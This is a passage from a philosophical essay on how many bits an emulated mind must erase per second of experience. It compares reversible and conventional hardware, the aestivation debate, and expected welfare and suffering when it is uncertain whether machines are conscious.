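If functionalism is right, experience itself adds nothing to n. A reversible mind only has to erase its records of corrected errors and any information from outside that it can't uncompute. Errors caused by heat could be extremely rare. Suppose a mind stores 10¹⁵ bits behind energy barriers of 100 kT, and each bit gets a trillion chances a second to flip. About one of the mind's bits would flip every 850 million years. Radiation and worn-out parts would cause many more errors than heat, and a slower mind accumulates more errors per second of experience.

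Input probably matters more. Someone watching a million-pixel black-and-white screen that changes at random 30 times a second takes in 3 × 10⁷ bits a second, and erasing them takes at least 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. A mind can often reduce this by quickly extracting what it needs. If a friend is sitting still, the mind can copy a million pixels of her face, work out which of 1,000 acquaintances she is, and store the answer. It can then reverse the recognition and use the unchanged original to clear the copy reversibly, keeping 10 bits instead of a million. If she moves before it finishes, it has to erase the parts of the image that it can no longer reconstruct.

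Under Aaronson's condition, n also includes the unpredictable fluctuations that the mind amplifies and records, but he doesn't give a rate for them.

Krauss and Starkman start from the premise that a finite memory fills up, which makes n the rate at which a mind discards memories it can't reconstruct. Their conclusion of about kT per computation would make n much larger, equivalent to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ erasures per second of experience for a mind that performs 10¹⁵ operations in that time. They also suggest, without deriving it, that a civilization of conscious beings needs log₂ Q to be more than 50 to 100, where Q is Dyson's figure for the entropy produced per moment of consciousness. That puts the minimum for the whole civilization somewhere between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ bits.

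| View | What the mind must erase | Size of n |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | corrected errors, and input it can't uncompute | could be close to zero |
| Aaronson's condition | the same, plus recorded fluctuations | unspecified |
| Krauss and Starkman's premise | memories it can't reconstruct | the rate of new information, once memory is full |
| Krauss and Starkman's conclusion | about one bit per computation | about 10¹⁵ for 10¹⁵ operations |

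### From 100 bits to 10²³

Since no view supplies a firm number, the table takes three widely spaced values at 300 K.

| Bits erased per second of experience | Least energy per second of experience | Experience per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 290 J | 3.5 milliseconds |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ J | 4 days |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 110 billion years |

The first value is Dyson's Q for a human being. It covers the heat of a whole body, so it gives hundreds of joules per second and offers no gain over a human body. The second corresponds to erasing one bit per operation in an emulation that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The third is roughly the information in 21 random letters, and represents a mind that erases only a brief summary of each second.

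A chocolate bar contains about a million joules, enough to power a human body for 83 minutes. The same energy could support a mind for 11,000 years if each second of experience took 10¹⁵ erasures, or for about 10¹⁷ years if it took 100.

If experience needs some logically irreversible steps, there is a limit to how much of it a joule can support, but that limit is uncertain by more than 20 orders of magnitude. Showing that n is greater than zero would therefore tell us very little about welfare. Having to erase 100 bits a second would add almost nothing to a mind's energy use, compared with what a human body uses.

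### Colder surroundings

The minimum is proportional to temperature, so a joule supports 100 times as much experience at 3 K as at 300 K. Distant space is at about 2.7 K, and a computer there could release its heat without a refrigerator. But cold surfaces radiate slowly, and a radiator at 4 K would lose a net of only about 11 microwatts per square metre. A mind running at human speed would therefore need a third of a square kilometre of radiator if n were 10²³, or 34 square centimetres if n were 10¹⁵.

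The background radiation that keeps space at this temperature is cooling as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore store its energy and wait. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and propose it as a reason why nobody has seen any aliens. In about 1.4 trillion years, the background will reach its lowest temperature, 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and a joule will be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as in space today. By this reckoning, the Earth's mass-energy could then power more computation than the observable universe could now.

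They also consider reversible computers, but point out that these still need blank memory and have to correct errors. They accept that the full gain is unattainable because erasures heat the computer. At about 10⁻³⁰ K, a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would take 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the entropy of a single erased bit. Their more realistic version runs at 10⁻⁸ K and performs 10⁹³ erasures in total, which would be enough for 10⁷⁰ seconds of experience if n were 10²³, or 10⁹¹ seconds if n were 100.

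### Why waiting may gain nothing

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the reason for waiting until the universe cools. They argue that erasure uses up negentropy, the shortfall of a system's entropy from its maximum, and that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. The temperature of space matters only if a computer has to release its entropy into the background radiation. Today there are plenty of other places to put it, because most matter is far from equilibrium.

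For example, two 2.6-gram pieces of copper might start at 400 K and 200 K. An engine driven by the heat flowing between them could power erasures and transfer the entropy to the colder piece until both reached 300 K. Their combined entropy would have risen by 0.12 joules per kelvin, enough to absorb 1.2 × 10²² erased bits. The temperature of space doesn't enter the calculation, so waiting for space to cool wouldn't increase the number of bits that could be erased.

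Waiting would be worthwhile only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it to a single temperature. The temperature difference between that matter and the cooling background would then be the only resource left, and using it early would waste most of it. Suppose a body and the background both start at 3 K. By the formula Bennett and colleagues derive, the body can erase 2.3 times as many bits if it uses the difference only once, when the background reaches 1.5 K, as it can if it uses it at 2.1 K and again at 1.5 K. If it used the difference continuously, it could erase almost nothing. Even at this stage, they suggest, a civilization could postpone the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a container and using that as a second store.

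Their objection seems right, and it shows that energy is an imperfect measure of what experience uses up. A joule turned into heat at 3 K creates 100 times as much entropy as one turned into heat at 300 K, which is why it allows 100 times as many erasures. The most experience possible per bit of negentropy is 1/n seconds at any temperature.

### What limits a reversible mind

If functionalism is right, a mind that takes in little from outside can erase so few bits that the Landauer bound hardly matters. Friction, noise, memory and time then determine how much experience a joule supports.

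At its best speed, the leaky circuit described earlier uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation. If a second of experience takes 10¹⁵ operations, a joule would support 83 minutes of experience. Spreading the mind over more circuits wouldn't help, because the extra circuits would leak too. At the best speed, the combined loss is proportional to the square root of the product of friction and leakage. To get ten times as much experience from a joule, engineers would have to reduce one of them by a factor of 100, or both by a factor of 10. Bennett and colleagues point out that errors at a constant rate set a best speed in the same way as leakage does.

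Without leakage, welfare per joule would have no single value. Earley's limit implies that a reversible machine's maximum rate of computation is proportional to √(power × mass). Doubling the rate of a given machine therefore takes four times the power, which halves the experience per joule. Doubling the machine's mass and power together doubles the rate without using more energy per operation. A civilization with plenty of matter could therefore live on very little energy, but only if it computed slowly.

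A mind that continues indefinitely also needs energy to erase memory. Bennett's checkpoint method leaves the starting state in memory, so a mind that reuses its memory has to erase an old starting state from time to time. The table gives new calculations for a mind whose state takes up 10¹⁵ bits, with one second of experience in each segment.

| Levels | Experience covered before an erasure | Most checkpoints held | Runs per segment | Bits erased per second of experience |
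|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 minutes | 11 | 58 | 10¹² |
| 20 | 12 days | 21 | 3,300 | 10⁹ |
| 30 | 34 years | 31 | 190,000 | 10⁶ |

Adding levels reduces the erasures but increases the number of runs, and every run adds friction. The figures in the last column are the most the mind would have to erase. It could erase less by first using its present memories to compress the old state, since a person still knows much of what they knew 12 days ago.

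### Whether repeated computations have value

With enough time, energy matters surprisingly little to what a civilization can compute. If a calculation takes T steps and S bits of memory on a conventional computer with unlimited negentropy, a reversible computer can do it with only about S bits of negentropy. The reversible computer needs roughly T^1.5 steps and S log T bits of memory, so a calculation of 10²⁰ steps would take about 10³⁰ steps and 66 times the memory. It can also use hardly any extra memory if it takes up to about 2^S times as long. These increases are large, but a civilization that erased a bit at every step would need vast amounts of negentropy instead.

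The comparison assumes that running the same computation again has no value. Once a closed computer has gone through all its possible states, it can only repeat itself. Extra energy would let it get through those states sooner, but this doesn't increase the total if repeated experiences add nothing and the computer has unlimited time. If every repetition counts, energy remains valuable because a faster computer fits more repetitions into the time available.

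The same question affects the checkpoint table. With 20 levels, the computer runs each second of the person's life about 3,300 times on average, and the friction heat grows by the same factor if the speed per operation stays the same. Welfare per joule is then about 3,300 times lower if only distinct seconds count, but unchanged if every run counts, because the experience grows as fast as the heat. The rule for counting repeated and reversed runs can therefore matter more than a large improvement in the hardware.

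### Choosing between kinds of hardware

Suppose someone can use one joule to run emulations that would have good lives. They are certain that an emulation on a conventional chip would be conscious, but think there is only a 1 per cent chance that one on a reversible chip would be. If emulations on the reversible chip were conscious, it would support a million times as much experience per joule. If the conventional option is worth 1 unit of welfare, the reversible one has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units. The reversible option would have the higher expected value at any credence above one in a million.

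For choosing between reversible and conventional chips, the relevant credence is the chance that a reversible emulation is conscious *if a conventional one is*. On Aaronson's view, neither is conscious, so it gives no reason to prefer conventional chips. The only views that favour them are those that tie experience to erasure or dissipation itself, and the thought experiment of replacing gates one at a time is a strong argument against such views. The right figure could therefore be much higher than 1 per cent. Choosing between reversible emulations and biological people is harder, because doubts about whether any emulation is conscious count against the emulations but not the people.

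The calculation also assumes that energy is the scarce resource. If circuits were scarce instead, and a reversible emulation needed 1,000 times as many of them, each circuit would support a thousandth as much experience. With a 1 per cent chance of consciousness, the reversible option would then be worth one hundred-thousandth as much as the conventional one. This seems the most practical objection, since reversible machines save energy largely by using more hardware and running it slowly.

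Even where energy is scarce, many people distrust arguments in which a small probability of an enormous gain decides everything. The highest and lowest values of n in the earlier table differ by a factor of 10²¹, so a one-in-a-trillion credence in the lowest would outweigh near certainty in the highest by a factor of a billion. The choice would depend on the tiny probabilities people assigned to theories they hardly believed, which nobody can estimate reliably. If someone gave any chance at all to a theory that promised infinite experience, that theory would outweigh every finite alternative.

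That objection is much stronger at one in a trillion than at 1 per cent. People routinely insure their homes against risks smaller than 1 per cent, and few would call this irrational. But the expected value still obscures the most likely outcome, which is that the civilization would fill its computers with minds that described happiness they didn't feel. The chance of this would be 99 per cent. The civilization couldn't discover the mistake by talking to the minds, because they would give the same answers whether or not they were conscious.

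A civilization could hedge by using both kinds of hardware. Giving 1 per cent of the energy to conventional chips would lower the expected value only from 10,000 units to about 9,900, and would guarantee that some of the minds had experiences. An even split would lower it to about 5,000 but guarantee half of what conventional chips alone would have provided. Sandberg and colleagues similarly suggest that a civilization with a convincing case for its ultimate values might still leave room for others, especially if it can't change its plans once it has started to colonize space.

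A civilization could also wait for a better theory of consciousness. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star like the Sun radiates away less than 0.1 per cent of its mass over its lifetime. If the civilization could turn the remaining mass into energy, it would lose little of its supply by waiting. The delay would still be a great loss to anyone who could have lived in the meantime.

### Irreversible steps as insurance

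Engineers could instead add logically irreversible steps to an otherwise reversible mind in case experience requires them. This raises the expected value if the chance of consciousness rises by a larger factor than efficiency falls. If the extra steps made the mind ten times less efficient but raised the chance from 1 to 50 per cent, the expected value would rise from 10,000 units to 50,000.

The insurance might require much less energy than that. A million extra erasures per second of experience would use at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules at 300 K, which is negligible next to the 2 × 10⁻⁴ joules that the emulation on leaky circuits would use. But if experience required 10²³ erasures a second, the insurance would use hundreds of joules a second and eliminate the saving.

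The steps would also have to be of the right kind, since putting a heater next to the computer would increase dissipation without changing the mind. Krauss and Starkman's view would require the mind to observe a changing world and forget some of what it saw, which an ordinary life would involve anyway. Aaronson's view would require fluctuations whose influence on the mind's thinking nobody could separate from the rest. Engineers could then no longer make a perfect backup, and the mind's decisions would become harder to predict. Even if this second kind of insurance used very little energy, the mind might give up real safeguards to satisfy a condition that could be false.

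### The same reasoning for suffering

The same figures imply that a reversible emulation of a brain in pain would produce 10,000 times as much expected suffering per joule as a conventional emulation that certainly feels the pain. With this much experience at stake, a 1 per cent chance of consciousness is far too high to ignore, even if it may be too low to justify calling a machine conscious.

Uncertainty about consciousness reduces the expected amounts of pleasure and pain in the same proportion. If a life would contain more suffering than happiness, doubting that anyone will live it makes creating it less bad in expectation, but never good. Adding irreversible steps makes the pleasure and the pain more likely to be real. The steps are therefore worth adding only for minds whose lives are likely to go well, and engineers would need to judge that before adding them.

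A company might test a dangerous plan on simulated people and choose reversible hardware because it believed this would prevent them from suffering. If they had a 1 per cent chance of being conscious, the expected suffering would be a hundredth of that from the same number of tests on conventional hardware. But if the company used the energy it saved to run a million times as many tests, the expected suffering would be 10,000 times that from the original conventional tests, so limiting the number of tests would matter more than the choice of hardware.

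Energy-efficient computation would also make it easier for suffering to continue unnoticed. An AA battery holds about 10,000 joules. At the Landauer bound and 300 K, that could run a mind for 110 years if each second of experience took 10¹⁵ erasures, and far longer if it took fewer. Real hardware is far less efficient, but as it improved, electricity use would become a less reliable way to tell whether someone was running minds on a large scale.

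Anyone who ignores a one-in-a-trillion chance of vast happiness when making decisions should, to be consistent, also ignore an equally small chance of vast suffering, unless they think preventing suffering is more important than creating happiness. On that view, a credence too small to justify building billions of reversible minds could still be a good reason not to build them.
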